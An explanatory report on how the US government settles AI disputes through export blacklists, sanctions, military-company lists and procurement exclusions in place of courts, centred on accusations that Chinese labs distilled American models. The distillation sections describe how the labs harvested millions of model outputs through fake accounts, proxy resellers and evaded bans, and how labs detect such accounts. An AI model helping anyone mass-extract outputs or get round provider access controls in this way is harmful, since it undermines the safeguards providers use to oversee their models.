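# Export Blacklists, Sanctions and Procurement Rules in Place of Courts: How Governments Settle AI Disputes

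## What courts and executive trade instruments each do

Governments settle disputes over artificial intelligence in two broad ways. In adjudication, an independent judge hears both sides, weighs the evidence and gives reasons, and the loser can appeal. With executive trade instruments, officials restrict who may buy from, sell to or deal with a company, without a trial. These instruments include export blacklists, asset freezes, lists of foreign military companies and government purchasing rules. Officials now use them on questions that a court could also hear, such as who copied whose model, whether a supplier may limit military use of its software, and whether a model is safe to release.

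Most of the cases are American. Congress has passed no general AI statute, but US officials already had many older laws they could use. *Artificial Intelligence and the Landscape of US National Security Law* (2024), a white paper from the law firm Steptoe, covered export controls, sanctions, investment screening and contract rules that already applied to AI companies. The Axios newsletter *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described the result as an "ad hoc system of company-specific interventions".

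### One dispute, two routes

Suppose an American AI lab finds that a foreign rival has trained a model on the outputs of the lab's own model, a practice engineers call distillation.

The lab can sue the rival in federal court for breach of its terms of service and perhaps theft of trade secrets. It must serve the rival abroad and persuade the judge that an American court has jurisdiction. The rival may ask the judge to dismiss the case on legal grounds. If the case survives, each side must share relevant evidence with the other. The lab produces account logs, the rival produces training records, and experts argue over whether the similarity between the two models has an innocent explanation. At trial, the lab must show that its claims are more likely true than not. The losing side may appeal. A lab that wins gets damages or an order telling the rival to stop. The judgment binds hardly anyone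 but the rival, and if the rival keeps its money and servers outside the United States, the lab must ask a foreign court to enforce it.

The lab can instead take the same account to the US Commerce Department, where it is a source of information and has no case of its own. Officials put the account in a file with whatever intelligence and public reporting they have. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury then votes, normally within 30 days of receiving a proposal, on whether to add the rival to the Entity List, the department's export blacklist. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* (2024) sets out the procedure. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, prints the new entry with a short explanation, and the rival may well learn of the case from this notice. An entry can take effect the day it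 is printed, as one batch of changes did on 28 March 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List*, 2025). From then on, any supplier needs a licence to send covered American goods to the listed company.

The court asks whether the rival copied the model and broke a duty to the lab. The committee applies the test in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* (2024), which requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a company is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A company can meet that test without having copied anything, and part of the risk may lie outside its control, for instance when its government keeps blocking American inspections. The lab collects no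 money but ends up with a weaker competitor, so the committee has reason to ask what its informants stand to gain.

### Four families of instrument

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The bureau can control a type of product, such as advanced chips, or a named buyer, through the Entity List. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, telling it that a named product now needs a licence. The rules apply to anyone, in any country, who exports, re-exports or transfers a covered item, and they also cover some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. The bureau may not put a US person on the Entity List under its general listing rule, but it can still restrict what an American firm sends abroad, as Commerce did in a June 2026 letter to Anthropic, the US lab that makes the Claude models.

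The Treasury administers sanctions in the strict sense, usually under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Under the act, the President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" and may then "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" financial transactions (text in Brennan Center 2020). The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control picks the targets. American persons and banks must freeze any of a target's property they hold and stop dealing with the target. The Treasury looks at the parties to a transaction, while Commerce mainly limits exports of particular goods (Cremean 2025, *AI Export Controls*). A freeze is harsher than an export limit because it also cuts off payments and services, and because many foreign banks comply to keep their access to dollars.

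The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) keeps a list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. Congress ordered the list in Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, and the Secretary of Defense decides who goes on it. At first the list was little more than a report to Congress, but Congress later attached penalties. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend contracts with a listed company, and the Homeland Security and Energy departments apply their own bars. From 2027, contractors may not supply certain products that include listed companies' goods or services, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). The June 2026 list names more companies than the previous one, several of them prominent global firms, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's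 *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026).

Procurement rules are the terms on which the government buys. An agency can write conditions into its contracts, or its head can exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk under federal purchasing law (41 U.S.C. § 4713). Contracting officers and contractors must comply, and contractors may have to drop the supplier from their subcontracts to keep their main contract. These rules apply to American firms as well as foreign ones. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic asks a federal appeals court to review a § 4713 notice against it. According to *D.C. Circuit Review*, on the law journal blog Notice & Comment, the dispute followed Anthropic's refusal to lift two limits on the use of its model, concerning lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans.

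### Why everyone else stops dealing with the target

A court order binds the defendant, whereas the four families of trade instruments mostly impose duties on other people, who have little reason to take risks for the target's sake. The Commerce Department fined FedEx, the parcel carrier, over packages that contained restricted items. Liability was strict, so officials did not have to show that FedEx knew what was inside. FedEx protested that it could not police the contents of everything it carried but, as Cremean recounts, lost at trial and on appeal. A supplier facing such a rule will often find it cheaper to drop a listed customer than to sort the lawful shipments from the unlawful ones.

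Customers leave blacklisted companies even before any rule requires them to. The clearest record comes from a case outside AI, *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. WuXi AppTec is a Chinese contractor that researches and makes drugs for other companies, and it earned about 70% of its 2025 revenue from American customers. The Pentagon put it on the military-companies list in June 2026. Within ten days customers were asking questions. Several then paused projects or moved them elsewhere, a supplier suspended shipments in writing, and an online marketplace made WuXi's services almost impossible to buy. A statute that might eventually forbid federal contractors to use WuXi's services in their government work did not yet apply, and the first list of companies under it was not due until December. Law firms were advising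 clients to switch anyway. The judge, James Boasberg, thought the customers were behaving rationally, since many of them depend on federal contracts or grants.

Some targets suffer less. The Chinese drone maker DJI has been on the same list since 2022, and Judge Garcia (2026) observed in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* that DJI, by its own account, still led its market. DJI had lost some large clients, but it sells to hobbyists and businesses all over the world. The damage seems to depend on how many of a company's customers need something from the US government.

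### What a judge may check

Officials have only the powers that Congress delegates to them, so a court can first ask whether a measure falls within those powers. Courts sometimes find that it does not. Importers challenged the tariffs that President Trump had imposed under the 1977 emergency act, and Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) reports that they won in the trade court in May 2025 and on appeal that August. After the Supreme Court agreed, customs officers were to stop collecting the duties on 24 February 2026, according to International Trade Insights' *Trade Law Update* (2026).

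Export law leaves less to argue about because Congress gave the executive such broad authority. In 2020 the Commerce Department put a spinning mill in Xinjiang on its export blacklist over forced labour, which the mill's owner denies. The owner argued that the clause creating the list refers to weapons, terrorism and similar threats but not to human rights. The mill stayed on the list after Judge Katsas (2022) answered, in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, that another clause allows "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the act, whose stated purposes include protecting human rights.

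A second check is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general statute on how federal agencies must act and how people can challenge them. A court must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. The judge reviews whether the agency considered the relevant factors, whether its explanation fits its evidence, and whether a reasonable mind could accept that evidence as adequate, but does not decide the matter afresh. This standard is fairly easy for agencies to meet. However, the judge looks only at the file the agency had and the reasons it gave at the time, so government lawyers cannot offer better reasons later.

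Two rulings in August 2026 applied the test. In DJI's case, the Pentagon had redacted everything except the heading of its finding that the company contributes to China's defence industry. The trial judge pieced together a justification from other parts of the report, but Garcia, writing for a unanimous panel, sent the case back because a court may not supply an agency's reasoning. In WuXi's case, officials had misread a web post as showing that a fund tied to a Chinese state arms maker owned 5.32% of the company. The figure in the post was the share of the fund's holdings that was in WuXi. WuXi calculated that the fund owned about 0.001% of the company. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found the designation probably unlawful and blocked it while the case continues.

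This test does not apply to the export blacklist. Congress exempted export-control functions from the act's rules on public comment and court review (50 U.S.C. § 4821; U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, 2026). Challengers can claim only that officials acted *ultra vires*, or beyond their powers, and they win only if the officials broke a clear and mandatory command. Katsas repeated an older judicial comparison of such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football. *Contrary to National Security*, an article in a Columbia law journal, suggests that FedEx's claim might have done better under the ordinary test.

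It is odd that courts review a place on the export blacklist far less closely than one on the Pentagon's list. The blacklist can cut a company off from its suppliers, while the direct legal effects of the Pentagon's list mostly concern government money. If Commerce had made the 5.32% mistake, a court probably could not have corrected it, because an ordinary error of fact does not count as *ultra vires*. The company might also never have noticed it. WorldECR (2025), a trade-controls journal, reported a recent records case in which a court found that Commerce had not properly justified keeping the committee's documents secret.

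Deference is the courts' habit of accepting the executive's judgement on some matters, above all national security. The case for it is serious because judges do not run intelligence services, they see one case at a time, and they cannot recall a weapon component that has already shipped. Elected officials also answer for foreign policy in a way that judges do not. But judges can tell a fund's portfolio from a company's share register without any expertise in intelligence, and the Pentagon lost on that point despite deference.

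Judges once deferred to any agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, under a doctrine called *Chevron* after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024 in *Loper Bright*. In *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, Moloney (2025) expects the ruling to cause particular trouble for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which relies on phrases as broad as "national security". That trouble may take a while to arrive, because the Court based *Loper Bright* on the Administrative Procedure Act, from which export controls are largely exempt, and left alone the separate deference judges give the executive on security.

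The last check is the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking a person's liberty or property without due process of law. Corporations count as persons, but a foreign company with no real ties to the United States usually cannot invoke this protection. A company that can invoke it must first show that it lost a protected interest, and harm to its reputation alone is not enough. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) found that the automatic loss of eligibility for government contracts met this requirement, and required the government to give a company notice and a chance to reply before listing it.

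How much process is due? The standard answer comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case about a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped without a prior hearing. The Supreme Court weighed three factors:

1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk of a mistaken decision under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and delay that those safeguards would bring.

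Eldridge lost, largely because routine medical reports made error unlikely and he could get a full hearing later, with back pay if he won.

A blacklisted company is worse off on both counts. Sovereign immunity, the rule that one generally cannot sue the government for money without its consent, means that WuXi could not recover its lost sales even if it won. WuXi also saw the Pentagon's internal report only after it had sued, though it would surely have found the percentage error if it had been given a few days with the report. The third factor depends on the instrument. If officials warn the target of an asset freeze, it may move the money the same day. It is harder to see what a publicly traded company could hide if officials told it that the Pentagon planned to stop buying from it.

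Courts and executive trade instruments differ most in speed, and the difference favours whoever acts first. DJI went on the military list in October 2022, asked the Pentagon to remove it, sued in October 2024 and won a partial victory in August 2026. A week later, both DJI and Hesai were still on the list, according to *Litigators of the Week* (Todd, 2026), an interview with the two companies' lawyers.

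| | Court judgment | Executive trade instrument |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Often years; a judge can issue a temporary order within weeks | Often immediate, on publication or receipt of a letter; any challenge then moves at the pace of the courts |
| **Evidence** | Both sides see it and can attack it; the accuser must prove the case | Officials build a file, sometimes with classified material; for the export blacklist, "reasonable cause" is enough |
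| **Reasons** | A judge explains the findings of fact and law; a jury may give only a verdict | Sometimes a single sentence in the Federal Register; a fuller report may emerge only in litigation |
| **Reach abroad** | Binds the parties; a foreign court must agree to enforce it | Works through suppliers, banks and contractors that answer to US rules, with no need for a foreign court |
| **Appeal** | To a higher court | Export blacklist: a request to the same committee, then *ultra vires* review only. Military list and Treasury sanctions: Administrative Procedure Act review, with deference. § 4713 exclusion: petition to a federal appeals court |

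## Why AI disputes leave the courts: the case of distillation

OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese developers of training on their models' answers without permission. Neither company appears to have sued, and both have instead taken the matter to Congress, officials and the public. Part of the reason is that distillation itself is legal and common around the world, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese rivals of abusing the practice, but also called it "widely used and legitimate" because labs use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A lab that sues therefore has to challenge how a rival got the answers or how it used them.

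### Four claims a lab could bring

Breach of contract is the most natural claim. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic does not let customers train competing systems without permission. The lab must show that the rival accepted those terms, broke them and caused a loss. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, and the rivals it accused reached it through proxy services that resell access. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of other customers. A rival can argue that only the reseller accepted the terms. Loss is even harder to prove. The real injury to the lab is a stronger competitor, and to put a figure on that, the lab must work out how many of the competitor's sales came from the lab's outputs rather than the competitor's own engineering.

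A further problem comes from a 2024 ruling in which William Alsup, a federal judge in California, dismissed the social network X's lawsuit against Bright Data, a company that scrapes websites. One of his reasons was that X was using its terms of service to control the copying of posts that belonged to its users, which would have given X its own private copyright system. A distiller could make the same argument about a chatbot's answers.

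Copyright binds strangers as well as customers, so it would avoid the reseller problem, but the lab probably has no copyright in the answers. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a work must have a human author, and nobody at the lab wrote what the model produced. The labs' standard terms also give the customer whatever rights exist in an answer. Besides, copyright protects expression, not methods, and a distiller mostly wants the method, such as how the model breaks down a coding task. OpenAI and Anthropic would also be arguing against their own position if they made this claim, since both have told judges that training on other people's text is fair use.

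Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, provided that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner must also show that someone obtained it by improper means. A distiller's use of fake accounts helps the lab show this, because the federal statute counts misrepresentation as improper. The lab's claim is weakest on secrecy. Its secrets are its model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its data and its training recipes, but the distiller took only answers, which the lab sells to the public, and the statute permits reverse engineering. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, a Just Security article, calls it a novel question whether systematically extracted outputs count as trade secrets at all. The lab can cite *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a federal appeals court held that scraping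 millions of insurance quotes could amount to misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote for free.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids access to a computer without authorisation. Just Security considers it perhaps a more direct fit than trade-secret law, because the distillers used false credentials to get past access restrictions. A 2016 appeals ruling supports this view, finding that a company broke the law by continuing to enter Facebook's site after Facebook had told it to stop and had blocked it. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren* (2021), which concerned a police officer who looked up a number plate for money. It ruled that someone who may use a system does not break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. The distillers' access was probably still unauthorised, because they used fake accounts and returned after being banned.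 But the act lets a plaintiff recover mainly the cost of investigating and repairing the intrusion, which is a small part of what the lab thinks it has lost.

### A defendant in China

A lab that files its best claim must then serve the defendant in China. China does not accept service of foreign court papers by post, so they normally go through a ministry in Beijing, which can take a year or more, though some American judges allow email instead. Questioning witnesses is harder, because China does not let American lawyers take depositions on the mainland. Its Data Security Law of 2021 also forbids companies to give foreign courts data stored in China without official approval, and this rule covers the training records that would prove or disprove the copying.

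The lab can still win. A judge can enter judgment against a company that never appears, or let a jury assume that missing records would have hurt the company's case. But then the lab has to collect. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's judgments. Chinese courts have enforced a few American ones since 2017, but a finding that a leading Chinese AI company owed its success to cheating would severely test their willingness to do so. Arbitration awards are easier to enforce across borders because both countries have joined the New York Convention. However, an award generally binds only those who agreed to arbitrate, which may again mean the reseller.

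To prove its case in court, the lab would also have to produce account logs and explain how it detects distillers. A court can limit such material to outside lawyers and experts, but a rival could learn a lot from even a rough idea of what gets an account banned. The logs also contain other customers' conversations. In the newspapers' copyright suits against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in 2025 to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. The defendant would surely also ask how the lab had trained its own models, and could demand the relevant records. After Anthropic published its accusations, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", and China's commerce ministry says many American companies have distilled Chinese models.

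Prosecutors have stronger powers than private plaintiffs, but according to a Just Security article, indictments of people in China would be hard to enforce under any statute. The article therefore favors measures that do not require a defendant to appear in court.

### From complaint to threat

In February 2026 OpenAI wrote to the House Select Committee on China, which has no power to award damages. The company reported that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of OpenAI's models automatically, and had hidden the origin of their requests by sending them through third-party routers.

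Anthropic published its own account on 23 February. It accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three and the one politicians usually mention in speeches.

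Anthropic said it identified the companies responsible by matching internet addresses and request metadata, and in some cases by sharing findings with other companies that had seen the same behaviour. Accounts working for DeepSeek shared payment methods and were active in synchronised patterns. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic released a new model, and it switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is fairly good evidence of who sent the requests, and a jury might well accept it, but it comes from the accuser, and no opposing expert has examined the logs.

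An article in Just Security proposed a response in three phases. The Commerce Department would first put the three labs on its Entity List. The President would then declare an emergency over the theft of AI capabilities, bar American cloud companies from supplying the labs with computing power for training, and sanction individual executives and resellers. If the labs continued, the Treasury would freeze their assets. Each step would include conditions for reversing it, to give the labs a reason to stop. The article acknowledged that Beijing might retaliate by withholding critical minerals.

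The government moved more slowly. In April Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, accused actors "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation campaigns in a memo that named no companies. Even Keel News (2026) reported that the administration would help American labs detect distillation and look for ways to punish it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill that would set up a process for identifying offenders and authorise sanctions against them. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, according to TechRadar. PC Gamer reported that China's embassy in Washington called the accusation "pure slander".

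Moonshot released a model called Kimi K3 on 16 July and said it outperformed every other model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. American technology shares fell. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that "we have the ability to sanction" foreign models that steal from American companies (Quartz, 2026). The next day the White House alleged that Moonshot had built K3 by improperly using Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model, and it threatened sanctions, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026). But Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on his company's systems, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

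Moonshot planned to publish K3's full weights on 27 July, eleven days after the release. Even the fastest judge would have had trouble acting before then. Once the weights were published, anyone could keep a copy, and neither a court order nor a blacklist could recall the copies.

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the FBI made the accusation official in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that since late 2024 the six had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They listed the American models that each company had used. Their three main recommendations were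 that American labs detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share intelligence.

The agencies wrote in this advisory that DeepSeek drew on a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and two of the listed models came out after mid-2025: GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have got the dates wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away under a licence that permits almost any use. These problems do not make the main accusation false, and Anthropic's evidence about the accounts does not depend on them. But in a lawsuit the accused companies could have raised them before anyone ruled on the matter.

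### What Washington has done so far

Chinese state media published a protest from the commerce ministry on 21 October 2026. Although its headline refers to sanctions, Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the ministry was objecting first of all to an order that told US federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. A second Xinhua version, datelined 20 October, shows that the ministry had spoken the day before.

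That order is a purchasing rule and covers only DeepSeek. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), citing the Federal Register notice, reports that the Homeland Security secretary issued it under a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, including other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology. The order is dated 24 July, two days after the White House accused Moonshot, but the government did not publish it until 20 October. Its stated reason is the risk to sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026), not distillation.

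In the same statement the ministry attacked a second measure, which did concern theft. On 19 October the State Department announced sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who had copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files from the company's network. They were Ding's start-up Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, the incubator MiraclePlus, which had given Zhisuan seed capital, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. The department acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which requires sanctions for significant theft of trade secrets. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) describes a ban on American investment in the five, a narrower penalty than an asset freeze. Ding stole documents, so the case does not raise the question of whether a model's answers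 can be a trade secret.

No AI developer appears to have been sanctioned for distillation. The US Commerce Department put Z.AI, then known as Zhipu, on its export blacklist in January 2025, but for helping to modernise China's military. An interagency committee recommended DeepSeek for the same list, but the White House held the decision back, according to TechRadar's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*.

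The American labs' own defences and a Commerce Department rule of 19 November seem to have hurt the Chinese labs more than any threat of sanctions. Z.AI missed its November date for a new flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is some evidence against the Just Security article's argument that private defences could not change the labs' behaviour. The Commerce Department rule restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

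### China's reply, and how much distillation explains

The Chinese government first answered directly on Kimi K3 in late July, in a statement that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The spokesperson argued that the American accusations had no evidence or legal basis, that Chinese models had followed American ones at extremely short intervals, and that some were already among the world's best. The spokesperson also said that American companies distilled Chinese models for their own research, and that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. The statement called it a double standard to punish Chinese companies for a practice common on both sides.

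After the September advisory the ministry went further and called distillation a neutral technique by which models learn from one another. It promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Chinese officials were a little more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that some of the collecting might amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard but was open to acting against real theft, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. It made no concrete commitment.

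Much of this reply is correct, and both Anthropic and Kratsios have conceded that distillation has legitimate uses. Chinese researchers have also been open about it. In a 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train an Alibaba model. But the ministry mostly defends the technique, while the stronger American complaint is about false accounts and evaded bans. As CSET notes, the ministry also denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models at all, while defending the practice as normal.

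Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot released K3 five weeks later. That is too little time to train a model of 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch, so K3 can't have been built mainly on Fable. However, a lab can add a rival's answers in the last stage of training, when it teaches a nearly finished model particular skills, and MiniMax's switch within 24 hours shows how quickly a lab can start collecting them. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable's answers to improve K3 late in its training.

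Accounts differ on how much of China's AI progress comes from distillation. The three agencies called it the core of the six companies' strategy, and a US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic said China's advances depend "in significant part" on American models. The public figures cannot settle the question. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that Anthropic's numbers describe campaigns against Claude and do not measure the practice across China.

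The number of exchanges is a poor measure of their effect. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude ran to 5,000 tokens, a generous guess, they would total 750 million tokens, while DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 20,000 times as many. But developers use such data in late training, where a few thousand good examples can change how a model reasons. Z.AI's delay is better evidence because it suggests what happens when the supply shrinks. The company fell behind schedule but, according to the news report, still released an improved version of an older model on the Monday of that week. The official who speaks of the "main reason" has not publicly supported that claim, and a committee deciding on a blacklisting would not need to prove it.

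### AI disputes that stay in court

Many AI disputes still go to court. Authors sued Anthropic for using their books. In June 2025 Judge Alsup found that training on the books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Newspapers are suing OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in 2025 over trade secrets it believes its departing engineers took.

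One older case involved something very close to distillation. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued the start-up Ross Intelligence in 2020 for training a competing search tool on Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries that its editors write. A federal judge in Delaware rejected Ross's fair-use defence in 2025. Ross had used a competitor's product to build a rival to it, much as the Chinese labs are accused of doing. But human editors had written the headnotes, so Thomson Reuters could sue for copyright infringement, and Ross did business in the United States, so a US court had jurisdiction over it.

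Chinese AI companies can be sued in US courts. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in California in September 2025, accusing it of copying their characters with its video generator. The studios faced the same problems of service and enforcement that an AI lab would face, but they had clear copyrights and a statute that allows up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed. Anthropic had neither when it accused MiniMax of distillation five months later.

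The remedies sought also differ. Authors and studios mostly want payment, which a court can order, or a licence on better terms, which a court can push the parties towards. A lab that fears losing its lead wants its rival slowed down, and cutting off the rival's access to chips does that far better than a judgment for past damages. The government also has its own concern, raised in Just Security, that capabilities taken from American models will reach the Chinese military without their safeguards, a harm for which no private plaintiff could sue. The same argument answers the charge of hypocrisy, since American labs that infringe copyright can be taken to court, while the distillers in practice cannot. This is a fair reason to treat the two groups differently, but it does not explain why the accused should have less chance to dispute the facts, on which the security argument itself depends.

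Ding's case led to both a prosecution and sanctions. A jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The judge later dismissed the espionage counts and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The October sanctions were based on the same theft, so a court had at least tested the central facts. But the sanctions also covered MiraclePlus and its funds, and the jury had not been asked what the investors knew.

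## How a company gets on and off an export blacklist

The State Department could cite a trial when it sanctioned Ding's investors, but the Commerce Department can put a company on its export blacklist, the Entity List, before prosecutors bring any charges. By September 2025 the list covered more than 3,400 parties, according to Kharon, a firm that sells data on sanctions and trade restrictions. They include chipmakers and the institute that keeps Beijing's standard time.

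### What officials must believe

The US government can list a company if specific facts give it "reasonable cause to believe" that the company threatens American interests. This test closely resembles the one the Supreme Court set in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) for when a police officer may briefly stop someone in the street. A hunch is not enough. A company can stay on the list for years, though, far longer than the minutes a street stop lasts.

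The regulation gives five examples of conduct that can justify a listing: supporting terrorists, strengthening the armed forces of states that the US government classes as sponsors of terrorism, dealing in conventional weapons against American interests, obstructing an inspection, and acting in a way that risks a breach of the export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these are only examples, so officials may list a company for other conduct. The list began in 1997 as a warning about buyers linked to weapons of mass destruction. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) later widened the grounds and, in the same rule, stated explicitly that a listed party may ask for removal. Moloney argues that the list's scope is still expanding without clear justification.

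Commerce had listed Chinese AI companies before, including SenseTime and Megvii in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang. Its listing of Zhipu, now called Z.AI, set the precedent for a company known mainly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. On 16 January 2025 the Federal Register (2025) printed entries for ten Zhipu companies. The one-sentence explanation was that they help to modernise China's military by developing and integrating advanced AI research. The notice named no product, customer or military unit. It took effect the same day, though suppliers had until 18 February to complete shipments already on their way.

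Zhipu replied that it had all the core technology it needed and that the listing would not significantly affect its business, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*. Zhipu has kept releasing competitive models since. The United States had restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to all Chinese buyers since 2022, so the listing probably hurt Zhipu less than it would have hurt a company in a country such as Singapore.

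### A majority to add, unanimity to remove

The End-User Review Committee, an interagency body chaired by Commerce, decides on listings. It has four permanent members, and any member agency can propose a name. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's procedures in Part 744 of the export regulations, adding a company takes a majority vote, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote.

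This asymmetry makes mistakes hard to undo. Suppose the committee lists a company by three votes to one, and the company later shows that officials had confused it with another firm. If three agencies accept the correction and one does not, the company stays on the list, because removal requires a unanimous vote.

Suppose four agencies decide independently, and each has an 80% chance of accepting a sound petition. At least three would accept it about 82% of the time, but all four would do so only about 41% of the time. Real agencies talk to each other and follow each other's lead, so the actual gap could be smaller.

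There is a good argument for the unanimity rule. Nobody can recall an advanced chip once a smuggler has passed it on, but the committee can always list or delist a company later. The rule also stops one department from agreeing to delist a company as part of a negotiation when the Pentagon objects. However, the same rule covers companies that have promised to reform and companies that officials confused with someone else, and the argument is much weaker for the second group. The agencies that vote also don't suffer the consequences of a wrong listing.

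A single agency's objection to a removal can be overruled. An agency that loses a vote can take the matter to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the President. The Advisory Committee and the Review Board can order a removal without unanimity. But only a member agency can escalate, so the company needs a department willing to argue its case against the others.

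### What a listing stops

Commerce need not warn a company before listing it. The committee can also send suppliers an "is informed" letter instead of publishing an entry. In urgent cases officials may notify a supplier orally, if they follow up in writing within two working days.

Most recent entries, including Zhipu's, require a licence for every item subject to the export regulations, which cover almost anything made in America, including office laptops. Suppliers cannot use the licence exceptions that let them ship many goods elsewhere without applying for a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a narrow exception for the safety of civil aircraft in India and Pakistan.

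Each entry also states how officials will treat applications. Under "case-by-case" review, they start with no stated leaning. Under a "presumption of denial", which Zhipu received, they refuse unless the supplier gives them a strong reason to approve. The supplier usually makes the application, so a listed company depends on its suppliers being willing to pay lawyers for a request that will probably fail.

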